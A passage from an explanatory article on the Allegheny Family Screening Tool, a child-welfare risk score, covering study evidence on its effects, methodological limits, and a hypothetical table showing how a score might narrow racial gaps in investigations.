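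Teams with the score screened in fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of them to a less intrusive kind of assessment. They did not investigate more high-risk referrals, and the effects faded over time. The display itself seemed to have some influence. Teams were more likely to open a formal investigation when a family's predicted risk was just high enough to turn the screen from orange to red than when it fell just short.

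The morning and afternoon meetings were not as alike as the comparison requires. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 percent of their referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, so the raw difference is in the opposite direction from the estimated effect. The estimate therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between the meetings. They wanted to compare how morning and afternoon decisions had each changed since before the launch, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps kept them from distinguishing the two throughout the period.

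The study provides only indirect evidence about racial gaps. Haim and Vaithianathan do not report in their main analysis whether the score affected Black and white families differently, and the county had no record of race for 44 percent of the children. Fewer investigations of low-scoring families could narrow the gap if low-scoring Black families there had been investigated more often than other low-scoring families, as in the Colorado trial, but nobody has shown that they were.

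### How an unequal score can make decisions more equal

Many Allegheny workers believe the score is biased against Black families, who do receive higher scores on average. But before the tool, staff also treated Black families differently from other families with the same score. Seeing the score can reduce this difference in treatment, so the tool does not necessarily widen the overall racial gap.

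In the made-up example below, half of the Black families and 30 percent of the white families have a high score. Investigating only those families would produce a gap of 20 percentage points in investigation rates. Without the score, staff investigate Black families more often than white families at every level of risk. When staff can see the score, they investigate Black and white families with similar scores at the same rate.

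| For every 100 families in each group | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Have a high score | 50 | 30 |
| Investigated without the score: high-scoring | 35 (70%) | 18 (60%) |
| Investigated without the score: others | 20 (40%) | 21 (30%) |
| **Total without the score** | **55** | **39** |
| Investigated with the score: high-scoring | 40 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Investigated with the score: others | 15 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
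| **Total with the score** | **55** | **45** |

The racial gap falls from 16 points to 10, even though the scores are more unequal than the staff's decisions ever were. The remaining gap comes entirely from the scores. If Black families score higher partly because callers report them too readily, the tool does nothing to correct that unfairness. Workers can therefore be right that the score is unfair even if the county is right that it made decisions more equal.

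In the example, staff investigate six more white families and the same number of Black families as before. A Black family that should never have been reported is no better off. Whether the change is progress depends on how many of those six white families had children in danger. Screeners who worry that abuse of white children gets missed would welcome the change, but those who mainly want to spare Black families needless investigations might not.

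Many Allegheny workers resented the high-risk default, with its written reasons and meetings about overrides, yet it seems to be the part of the tool that narrowed the racial gap most. When supervisors can easily override a high score, they can correct its mistakes, but they can also override scores more often for one race than for the other.

Workers' most common complaint was about system involvement, not race, and the evidence somewhat supports it. In Eiermann's study, the highest-risk children tended to come from families with repeated agency contact and public assistance. But the counties he studied used different tools at a later stage, and extra confirmations among these children could be a response to real danger. In the Colorado trial, there was no sign that teams with the score investigated low-income children more, although following the score alone would have led them to do so.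 Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the AFST's effect on the gap between Black and white families, but not on the gap between families with and without a history of public services.
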